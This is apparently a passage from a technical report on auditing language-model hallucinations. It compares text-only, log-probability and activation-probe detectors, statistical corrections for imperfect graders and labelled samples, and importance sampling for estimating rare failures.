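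To measure P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, the auditor shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". This avoids the problem of phrasing, because a correct answer in unusual words can have a high perplexity and still get a P(True) of 0.95. An auditor without log-probabilities can ask for a verdict in words instead. When Agnimo and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-2-13B's summaries and other document-based answers, the text version had the higher AUROC, at 0.67 compared with 0.63.

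Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, combines repeated answers with probabilities. The auditor collects several answers to one question and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if an inference model finds that each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of probability in group c. Say an auditor asks ten times where a certain painter died. Six answers mean Paris, though one reads "Paris", another "He died in Paris" and a third "in the French capital". Three answers mean Lyon and one means Geneva. If every answer counts equally, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

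$$SE = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score 2.30. The three wordings of "Paris" don't raise the score, although a detector based on word probabilities would treat them as three different answers.

With log-probabilities, the auditor can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting how often it appears. If the weights were 0.80 for Paris, 0.17 for Lyon and 0.03 for Geneva, the score would fall to 0.58. But counting captures much of the same information, because the software produces likely answers more often than unlikely ones. That is why Li and colleagues can class semantic entropy as a log-probability method while Wang and Zhang class it as a text-only one.

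### Probes on hidden states

At weight level, the usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which this literature calls hidden states. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

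Here h is the list of activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. For example, if h is (0.5, −1.2), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 1.2 and the probability of an error is 0.77.

To find w and b, the auditor runs the model on a set of questions, marks each answer right or wrong, records the activations for each answer, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. An auditor who has already graded 1,000 answers to measure an error rate can reuse them to fit the probe. The weights apply only to the model that produced the activations, so a new model needs a new probe.

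The probes in Li and colleagues' comparison vary this method. SAPLMA replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. MIND uses a larger network and takes as input both the last token of the answer and the average over all its tokens. The semantic entropy probe is linear. Its original version was trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which requires repeated answers to the training questions but no answer key. Li and colleagues instead trained it on answers labeled right or wrong, like the other probes.

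### What the comparisons found

Li and colleagues had each of their four main models answer questions from 17 datasets covering trivia, reading, summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against references. The detectors all scored the same answers, so differences between detectors don't come from different questions. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets.

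| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only detectors, average | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Log-probability detectors, average | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weight-level detectors, average | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Best text-only detector | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Best log-probability detector | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Best weight-level detector | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

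Weight-level access would gain an auditor 0.04 to 0.07 over log-probabilities if they picked a detector well, but almost nothing if they picked at random. The weight-level detectors SAPLMA and MIND each beat every detector with less access on all four models, so luck doesn't explain the gain, even though the comparison includes twice as many weight-level detectors as text-only ones. Log-probabilities helped clearly on the Qwen models and hardly at all on the Llama models.

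Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Llama-3.1-8B called software tools, SAPLMA scored 0.93, perplexity 0.83 and the best text-only detector 0.79. On news summaries, the task most similar to clinical notes, no detector at any access level scored above 0.70 on any of the four models. SelfCheckGPT had the highest score on that task, on Llama-3.2-3B, ahead of every detector that read activations.

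The methods also differ in speed. Agreement-based detectors needed five extra answers per question, and SelfCheckGPT took about 440 seconds to process 100 examples, while perplexity and SAPLMA each took less than 5. The delay hardly matters to an auditor who checks a fixed sample once, but a hospital that wants a warning beside every note would notice it.

Li and colleagues may have underestimated how well text-only methods can detect hallucinations, because their stated-confidence detector only asked the model for a number after its answer. Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods, including better ways to ask for confidence. They ran them on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with up to 500 questions from each of three open-ended datasets. The figures below are average AUROCs.

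| Text-only detector | All four models | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| List of candidates with probabilities, asked once | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| List of candidates, averaged over five answers | 0.83 | 0.81 |

None of the 24 methods was best in every test. SteerConf, which asks for confidence under several prompts that push the model towards caution or boldness, gave the best separation for the two Qwen models. Averaging lists of candidates over repeated answers worked best for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. On multiple-choice questions, the best method had the model argue for every option before rating them all. These results come only from question answering, so the 0.83 doesn't mean that text-only detectors beat the probes in the first table. The results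 do show that an auditor with text access should ask for confidence repeatedly, and ask about alternatives, before concluding that deeper access is necessary.

Agnimo and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks, using three older models (Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2). On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, most measures separated right answers from wrong ones moderately or well. On RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked statements that a supplied document didn't support, most performed close to chance. One possible reason is that a model can add an unsupported detail with little measured uncertainty, since the detail may be common knowledge or a natural next phrase.

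On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, all 46 uncertainty measures were worse at detecting hallucinations than the number of tokens in the answer. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty measure, which uses the model's attention weights (part of its internal calculations), had 0.69. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and 85% of the longest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 27% of the shortest fifth. Among answers of similar length, token count was barely better than chance. An auditor who tests a detector on answers of mixed length should therefore compare it with token count, which requires only the text.

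### Access or labels?

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the text-only and log-probability detectors used no labeled answers, while most of the weight-level detectors were trained on labeled answers from 60% of each dataset, so the effect of deeper access is mixed with the effect of labels. Two weight-level detectors that made little or no use of labels give some idea of what activations add alone. EigenScore, which measures how much the activations spread out over repeated answers, averaged 0.61 to 0.65. CCS, which looks for a pattern in the activations that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial, averaged 0.57 to 0.60. It used labels only to decide which end of the scale meant "wrong". Perplexity, which also needs no labels, beat both on all four models.

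Training on labels also improves log-probability detectors. Moslonka and colleagues trained a version of their entropy score that learns separate weights for the most likely token, the second most likely and so on, and also accounts for the most uncertain position in the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training raised the average AUROC over four models from 0.77 to 0.84. That gain of 0.07 equals the best probe's largest lead over the best log-probability detector in the first table. The two comparisons use different models, so this can't prove that a trained log-probability detector would match a probe, but it greatly weakens the case for reading activations.

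Even text-only detectors can learn from labels. Wang and Zhang describe APRICOT, which trains a separate model to predict from the question and answer alone how likely the audited model is to be right. Such a detector might learn that a chatbot is bad at questions about drug doses. Li and colleagues did not include a trained text-only detector, so their results can't show how much of a probe's success comes from patterns already visible in the questions.

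Training a probe on labeled answers doesn't guarantee that it will detect hallucinations well either. The ICR probe, which follows how activations change from layer to layer, was trained on the same labeled answers as SAPLMA and averaged only 0.59 to 0.61. The linear semantic entropy probe ranged from 0.62 on Qwen3-8B to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The number of labeled examples matters too. To measure costs, Li and colleagues ran the detectors on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, using about 60 of them for training. SAPLMA averaged 0.58 in this run, compared with 0.72 on the full datasets, and MIND fell from 0.72 to 0.63. These figures are rough because each dataset had only about 20 test answers, but they suggest that an auditor with a few dozen graded answers should use a detector that needs no training.

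### New questions and longer answers

A probe that works on questions like its training examples may fail on others. Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on separate parts of the same dataset, which is the easiest case. A hospital would want a probe trained on last year's notes to work on a new ward's notes, and their results don't show whether it would.

Moslonka and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with log-probabilities. They trained their detector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to WebQuestions, a second set of factual questions.

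| Detector | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, ten answers | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Entropy score, untrained | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Entropy score, trained on TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The trained detector lost 0.15, but the untrained ones lost 0.11 and 0.12, so most of the drop came from harder material rather than the training. The benefit of training shrank from about 0.07 to 0.04. In a further test, the models answered 50 questions about an 81-page financial report with and without the relevant pages. The detector trained on trivia identified the answers written without the pages with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.82 for the untrained score and 0.69 for SelfCheckGPT. This is encouraging, but an answer written without the relevant pages is not necessarily wrong.

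The choice of detector transfers less well. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 measures separately for each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between tasks on the same model, tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13. Between models on the same task, it was 0.66 to 0.71 for questions and long articles about Wikipedia topics, and 0.30 to 0.34 for the other two tasks. Knowing which detector works best on trivia is therefore little help in choosing one for summaries, at any level of access.

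Agnimo and colleagues' results for longer answers are uneven. Within groups of RAGTruth answers of similar length, the plain probability of the answer still helped detect hallucinations for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.75, but it was near or below chance for both Llama models. For Llama-2-13B, the AUROC of the measure based on attention weights rose from 0.50 on the shortest answers to 0.77 on the longest. Detectors based on how unusual an answer's activations are performed poorly in nearly all cases. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer's activations need not look unusual, because the same model also produces the correct answers.

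Some published figures are much higher, and auditors should check how researchers obtained them. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.986 for a probe that reads activations from many layers of Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. For TriviaQA, however, the wrong answers came from another model, Gemma-2-2B, and the right ones were the dataset's reference answers. A probe could score well on such a test by distinguishing Gemma's style from that of the reference answers. An audit needs to separate a model's own right answers from its own wrong ones, which is harder.

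Alvi and colleagues also report strong results in French, Bangla and Amharic, but they used machine translations of the same questions and answers, so these results don't show whether the method works on new subjects. The method ran Gemma's answers through Llama or Mistral, so it needed only the text of those answers. An auditor could do the same with a closed chatbot by running its replies through an open-weight model and training a probe on the open model's activations.

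### Errors that a model repeats

All agreement-based detectors miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model learned a false claim in training, it may give the same wrong answer every time and assign it a high probability. SelfCheckGPT then finds no contradictions, and both semantic entropy and perplexity are low. Moslonka and colleagues list such confident errors as a basic limit of their own method. Alvi and colleagues cite Simhi and colleagues (2025), who showed that a model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it has the correct knowledge.

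A short calculation shows how much these errors can cost. Suppose that a share s of a model's wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones. A detector based on consistency can only guess in those cases, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and at best it is perfect on the rest:

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-s)\times 1 + s \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

If 40% of wrong answers are of this kind, the AUROC can't exceed 0.80, however many times the auditor repeats the question. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 might therefore catch 60% of the errors perfectly and miss the rest completely. For a hospital, the missed errors could be the most dangerous, because nothing in the software's behaviour suggests they are wrong.

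Activations might still distinguish such errors, and TruthfulQA offers a rough test, since its questions invite common misconceptions that models pick up from human writing. Li and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on this dataset and on TriviaQA are:

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (text) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity (log-probabilities) | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA (activations and labels) | 0.92 | 0.77 |

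Activations did not improve detection on ordinary trivia, but the SAPLMA probe, which uses them, had a clear lead on misconceptions and also led on the other three models. This is the best evidence in these studies that weight-level access helps detect confident errors. However, SAPLMA had also trained on other labelled TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learned to recognise trick questions. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions would show which explanation is right.

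Another text-only approach is to compare the model's answer with a different model's. Separately trained models are less likely to repeat the same mistake, though they may share misconceptions common in their training data. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which this comparison added useful information, even when the second model was weaker.

### Limits of the evidence

Nobody outside the developers can run a probe on a closed model, so the comparisons across access levels use open-weight models. Most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets, where the best average AUROCs were 0.71 for text, 0.74 for log-probabilities and 0.80 for activations. The access levels ranked in the same order as for smaller models, but the ranking of text-only methods changed. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74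 and stated confidence 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B on the same datasets, but for the 70B model SelfCheckGPT fell to 0.67 and stated confidence rose to 0.71. The Wang and Zhang study includes stronger models, but even GPT-5-mini predates the GPT-6 series, and its results cover only text-based detectors.

The labels are another source of error, because in most of these experiments a language model labelled which answers were wrong. Moslonka and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma-3-12B, with human labels on 1,333 answers and found 95.7% agreement. Agnimo and colleagues repeated their tests with a second judge, which marked fewer long answers as hallucinated but left the comparison between detectors unchanged. Random mistakes by a judge pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so the detectors may be slightly better than they look. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, because a judge that tends to mark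 unusually phrased answers as wrong would make perplexity look more accurate than it is.

Some of the published differences are also too small to trust. For SelfCheckGPT on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.76). Their Qwen3-8B results on HotpotQA are all consistent with a test set that has only 64 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so changing a few answers could shift the results a lot. Li and colleagues also used the labelled test answers to decide whether a high or low value of each score meant higher risk. A detector that ranked the answers backwards would therefore still get an AUROC above 0.5, but an auditor without labels would not know to reverse its scores.

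AUROC doesn't measure what share of warnings are false, which a hospital would notice first. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong notes and also flags 20% of correct ones, which is typical of an AUROC near 0.88. If 300 of 1,000 notes are wrong, it flags 380 notes, and 63% of those are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 206 notes, and only 8 of those, about one in 26, are wrong. The AUROC is the same in both cases. Staff who find nothing wrong with 25 out of 26 flagged notes will probably stop reading the warnings. The next section covers further problems with using such scores to estimate an error rate.

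### Checking against a reference

All these detectors are substitutes for checking whether the answer is true. When an auditor has a reference answer or a source document, comparing the model's answer with it directly works better and needs only text. Moslonka and colleagues used a small model, Gemma-3-12B, as a judge. Given the reference answer, it agreed with people 95.7% of the time. If it was equally accurate on right and wrong answers, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.84 for their best detector on TriviaQA. The people judged the answers against the same references, so their agreement with the model measures its accuracy only if the references are correct.

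The detector studies themselves depend on checking answers against references. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the acceptable answers, and Wang and Zhang gave GPT-5.1 the reference answers for the open-ended questions. A detector in these experiments can at best reproduce what the reference check found, so its practical use is for answers that have no reference yet, such as a chatbot's answers to new user questions.

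For some of those answers, the auditor can search for evidence. In the long-answer task that Agnimo and colleagues used, a language model splits each answer into separate claims, a search finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a judge decides whether the passages support it. The result shows which sentence is wrong and what the evidence is, while a probe gives only a score. However, this method takes time, and its coverage is limited. Alvi and colleagues note that evidence-based methods depend on what the search retrieves, so a true claim about an obscure subject may look unsupported.

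An auditor can also combine the two approaches by running a low-compute detector on every answer, then using search mainly to check the answers rated riskiest. A detector that relies on agreement or log-probabilities would miss most confident errors, so the auditor should also check some answers rated low-risk.

The hospital's patient records already provide the reference, so an auditor who can choose between the records and the model's activations should ask for the records. They allow a direct check, whereas the best activation-based detector in Li and colleagues' comparison reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on news summaries, the task closest to the hospital's.

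## How can an imperfect hallucination detector yield a rate?

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 of a chatbot's answers and can afford to have experts check 1,000 of them. A detector can score all 100,000 at little cost, but the share it flags can differ from the hallucination rate. The size of the error depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags) and specificity (the share of correct answers it leaves unflagged). If both are 0.8 and 10% of the answers are wrong, the detector flags 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers and 18,000 of the 90,000 correct ones. The flagged share is then 26%, more than twice the true rate.

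The true rate can be recovered with some algebra. If θ is the true error rate, the flagged share is sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.26 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for evaluations in which a language model grades the answers.

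### Graders make the same errors

Human and automated graders also have a sensitivity and a specificity. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The verdicts matched the human labels 95.3% of the time. The model missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. If a chatbot had a true error rate of 10%, a grader with these error rates would report 17.6%.

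A high agreement rate is therefore only weak evidence that a measured hallucination rate is accurate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a grader agrees with the truth in 97% of cases, the rate it produces can still be off by 3 points in either direction. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a GPT-4 grader with 97% agreement. It reports hallucination rates from 5.85% in one domain to 47% in another. An error of 3 points would matter little at 47%, but it could account for about half of the 5.85% rate.

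Human graders also make mistakes, so a correction based on their labels recovers the rate they would have reported, which includes their errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) addresses this by having two models recheck the human labels in hallucination benchmarks, with people adjudicating. An auditor can do the same with a sample of the expert labels.

### When the correction fails

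The correction works only if the sensitivity and specificity are right for the answers under audit. Suppose the auditor measured both as 0.8 on an older set of questions, and the true error rate is still 10%. The last column shows what the formula returns if either the sensitivity or the specificity is different for the new answers.

| What is true of the new answers | Flagged share | Corrected rate |
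|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 26% | 10% |
| Sensitivity is 0.7 | 25% | 8.3% |
| Specificity is 0.75 | 30.5% | 17.5% |
| Specificity is 0.9 | 17% | −5% |

Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most answers are correct, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them. Dividing by 0.6 then magnifies that error.

Measuring specificity accurately enough is hard even without such a change. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The model was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.91 to 0.99. If a grader with this record flagged 8% of a chatbot's answers, the auditor couldn't rule out that every flag was a false alarm. The paper then applies the same figures to 65,704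 pairs and lists the assumption that they stay constant as a limitation.

Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works when the error rate changes, as long as the grader's behaviour depends only on whether an answer is correct. Formulas based on precision, the share of flags that are right, lack this advantage. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) estimates rates by multiplying the number of detections by precision and dividing by recall, another name for sensitivity. The detector in the opening example has a precision of 80% on a test set where half the answers are wrong, but only 31% where 10% are wrong. An auditor who used the 80% figure in the second case would get 0.26 × 0.8 / 0.8, or 26%, the same as the uncorrected rate.

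Graders make errors at different rates on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates made it appear 21.8 points less accurate. The 95% interval was 11.7 to 34.1 points, so this wrong result looked conclusive. With separate error rates for each model, the interval was too wide to show which was better. Fiedler advises auditors to report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and to weaken their claims when these are low or differ between models.

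Other recent methods build the grader's errors into the analysis from the start. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version for graders whose performance varies between kinds of output, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive. Both methods still need reliable information on how often the grader errs.

### Correcting with a sample of the same answers

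A safer approach is to check the detector on a random sample of the answers under audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this, which builds on older techniques from survey sampling. The auditor runs the detector on a large number N of answers, has experts label a further n, and computes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

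where f is 1 for a flagged answer and y is 1 for a wrong one. If the detector flags 26% of all the answers, and 27% of a labelled sample in which experts find 11% wrong, it overstates the rate in the sample by 16 points. The estimate is 26% − 16%, or 10%. However bad the detector is, this estimate is right on average, provided that the labelled sample is random and the detector wasn't trained on it.

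The plain method can still be less precise than the experts' own count, because false alarms add noise. Using the flagged share as a control variate, a quantity that correlates with the error rate and has a known average, reduces this problem. The labelled sample has slightly more flagged answers than the full set (27% against 26%), so it probably has slightly too many wrong ones. In the example, 31% of flagged answers and 3% of unflagged ones are wrong, a difference of 28 points. Each extra point of flagged answers therefore corresponds to about 0.28 extra points of errors, and subtracting these from 11% gives a best estimate of 10.7%. The plain method subtracts the whole point. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight of the correction from the data, so a poor detector gets a weight near zero and does little harm.

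### How many labels does a detector save?

With the best weight and unlimited unlabelled answers, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by the squared correlation between the detector's output and the truth:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)^2}{f(1-f)}$$

where f is now the flagged share. For the detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, this is 0.09 × 0.36 / (0.26 × 0.74), or 17%. For one at 0.9, it is 39%. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more with a yes-or-no detector and randomly chosen labels.

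The next table shows how many labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 expert labels used without a detector, when the true error rate is 10%. The numbers come from the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan and Gladen's correction | Plain prediction-powered inference | With the best weight |
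|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,940 | 1,940 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 1,560 | 1,040 | 610 |
| 0.95 | 650 | 540 | 390 |

An auditor using either of the first two methods with either of the first two detectors would do better to ignore the detector and count the experts' labels. Lee and colleagues derive a similar limit for the correction they recommend. At 0.9, the correction beats counting only if the error rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 0.8 it never does. They tested seven model graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, with 40 to 50 labels per comparison. Their 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the best weight, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's correction.

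An auditor who keeps all 1,000 labels can get a more precise estimate instead. The margin of error falls from 1.9 points to 1.7 with the detector at 0.8, and to 1.5 with the one at 0.9. These figures require far more unlabelled answers than labelled ones. With equal numbers of each, the saving is half as large. The saving also shrinks as the product improves. At an error rate of 1%, the two detectors would save only 2% and 7% of the labels.

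Model graders face a further limit when they assess the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader's verdicts are right no more often than the audited model's answers, using the grader can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Savings rose when they replaced Llama-3.1-405B's verdicts with the probabilities it gave to the answers. An auditor needs nothing from the audited developer to use log-probabilities this way, because the auditor can run an open-weight grader.

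### Choosing which answers to label

All of this assumes that experts label a random sample. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get a more precise estimate from the same labelling budget. The auditor labels each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the detector's expected squared error on it, then gives more weight to answers that had a low chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The auditor should first convert the detector's output to a probability, because a bare flag from the detector at 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.20, while the variance of the true labels is 0.09, and the paper's rule is to ignore a rating that poor.

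Once the flags are converted to probabilities of error, 31% for flagged answers and 3% for unflagged ones, the rule assigns half the labels to the flagged answers, which are the most uncertain and make up 26% of the total. In theory this raises the saving from 17% to 36% for the detector at 0.8, and from 39% to 64% for the one at 0.9. Choosing carefully which answers to label therefore helps almost as much as switching to the better detector. The theoretical saving is the same at lower error rates, but at an error rate of 1% only about one in 400 unflagged answers is wrong, and a few hundred labels can't measure that reliably.

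In practice, the auditor doesn't know in advance where the detector will be wrong. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested several strategies on data that people had already labelled in full. The data included 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems that cite evidence for what they write, and the goal was to estimate how often the evidence supported the answer. Their benchmark sorted answers into ten bands by score, labelled the same fraction of each band, and averaged the results, weighting each band by its size. RobustASI, an active method, beat the same procedure with random labelling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the benchmark for only four.

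A more careful method, which used a first round of labels to adjust the number per band, did better than the simple bands for 17 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Unequal labelling can also give a worse estimate when the detector is confidently wrong, because the auditor takes few labels where the errors are. I would start with the simple bands for an audit whose result someone may contest.

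### What deeper access is worth

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 has an AUROC of about 0.88, and one with 0.9 for both has an AUROC of about 0.965. Li and colleagues' best detectors for Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC of only 0.72 with text access and 0.78 with weight-level access. Under the same assumption, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 0.66 with text access and 0.71 with weight-level access. The table gives the resulting savings at a 10% error rate for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen3-14B, where the gap between the two kinds of access was larger.

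| | Labels saved, random sample | Labels saved, ideal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, text only | 4% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weight level | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B, text only | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, weight level | 6% | 15% |

Weight-level access would therefore save the auditor roughly 30 to 110 of every 1,000 labels, or $600 to $2,200 if an expert charges $20 to check an answer. Using the full range of scores instead of flags would raise the savings from random samples somewhat, but they would still be small. The case for access is stronger if each answer takes a specialist a day to check.

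An auditor who trains a probe on the 1,000 labelled answers can't simply use the same answers to correct it, because the probe will look more accurate on them than it is. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use one labelled sample for both training and correction by training on part of it, correcting on the rest and rotating the parts. They find this consistently more statistically powerful than setting some labels aside only for training.

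Reference answers would reduce the number of expert labels needed by far more, and they require no deeper access. The reference-based judge from the previous section, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.957, would cut that number by about 65%.

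## Can deeper access measure failures too rare to sample?

Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen notes and finds no severe errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean notes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but can't say that it is any lower. For n clean trials, the limit is

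$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that answers a million questions a day could fail 1,000 times a day. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean over 2,500 failures a day.

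Confirming Pieces' claim of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000 notes would take about 300,000 clean notes, which would cost $6 million to check at $20 a note. A product with a true rate of one in 200,000 would meet the claim but have a 78% chance of failing this test by producing at least one severe hallucination. This calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every severe error. If they miss a fifth of them, 3,000 clean notes show only that the rate is below 0.125%, rather than 0.1%.

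A failure can be rare because the question is rare, as when a model always gets a one-in-a-million question wrong. It can also be rare because the model fails on a common question only once in a million attempts. Plain sampling is equally slow in both cases, but the faster methods for each case need different access.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Say a chatbot answers a question about a drug dose correctly, with "500 mg", 99.99% of the time. It writes "50 mg" with a probability of 0.00008 and "5,000 mg" with a probability of 0.00002, so its error rate on this question is 0.0001. The auditor makes an altered copy of the model that writes "50 mg" 40% of the time and "5,000 mg" 10% of the time. Each wrong answer from the copy then gets a weight, which is its probability in the original model divided by its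 probability in the copy:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(y_i)}\, \text{wrong}(y_i)$$

where wrong(y) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Here both weights are 0.0002. About 50 of every 100 answers from the copy are wrong, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.0001. Its standard error is a tenth of the rate. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to match that.

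The method depends on a copy that produces every kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the copy writes "50 mg" half the time but "5,000 mg" only once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 100 answers then has a 99% chance of containing no "5,000 mg", and the estimate comes out near 0.00008, which misses a fifth of the errors. In the other 1% of samples, a single "5,000 mg" has a weight of 0.2 and pushes the estimate to about 0.002, which is about 20 times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, but a single estimate is almost never correct. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that the weights in a sample can look stable while the sample misses whole groups of failures.

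To compute the importance weights, the auditor needs the original model's log-probabilities for text that the copy wrote, so an interface that returns them only for the model's own replies isn't enough. Making the copy usually requires the model's parameters. If the auditor changes the mix of questions instead of the model, the correction depends only on how common each question is among users, so the auditor doesn't need log-probabilities. The auditor still has to find the questions that cause failures, and gradients can guide that search.

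### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using a setup that let them check their answers. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two and four layers. They generated the inputs with a formula that drew each token independently, for example from tokens common in Python code or Spanish text. They counted it as a "failure" when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

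For each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random examples to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never see a target.

Both importance sampling methods use gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's logit. The first adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method worked better on the smaller models, and the second on the larger ones.

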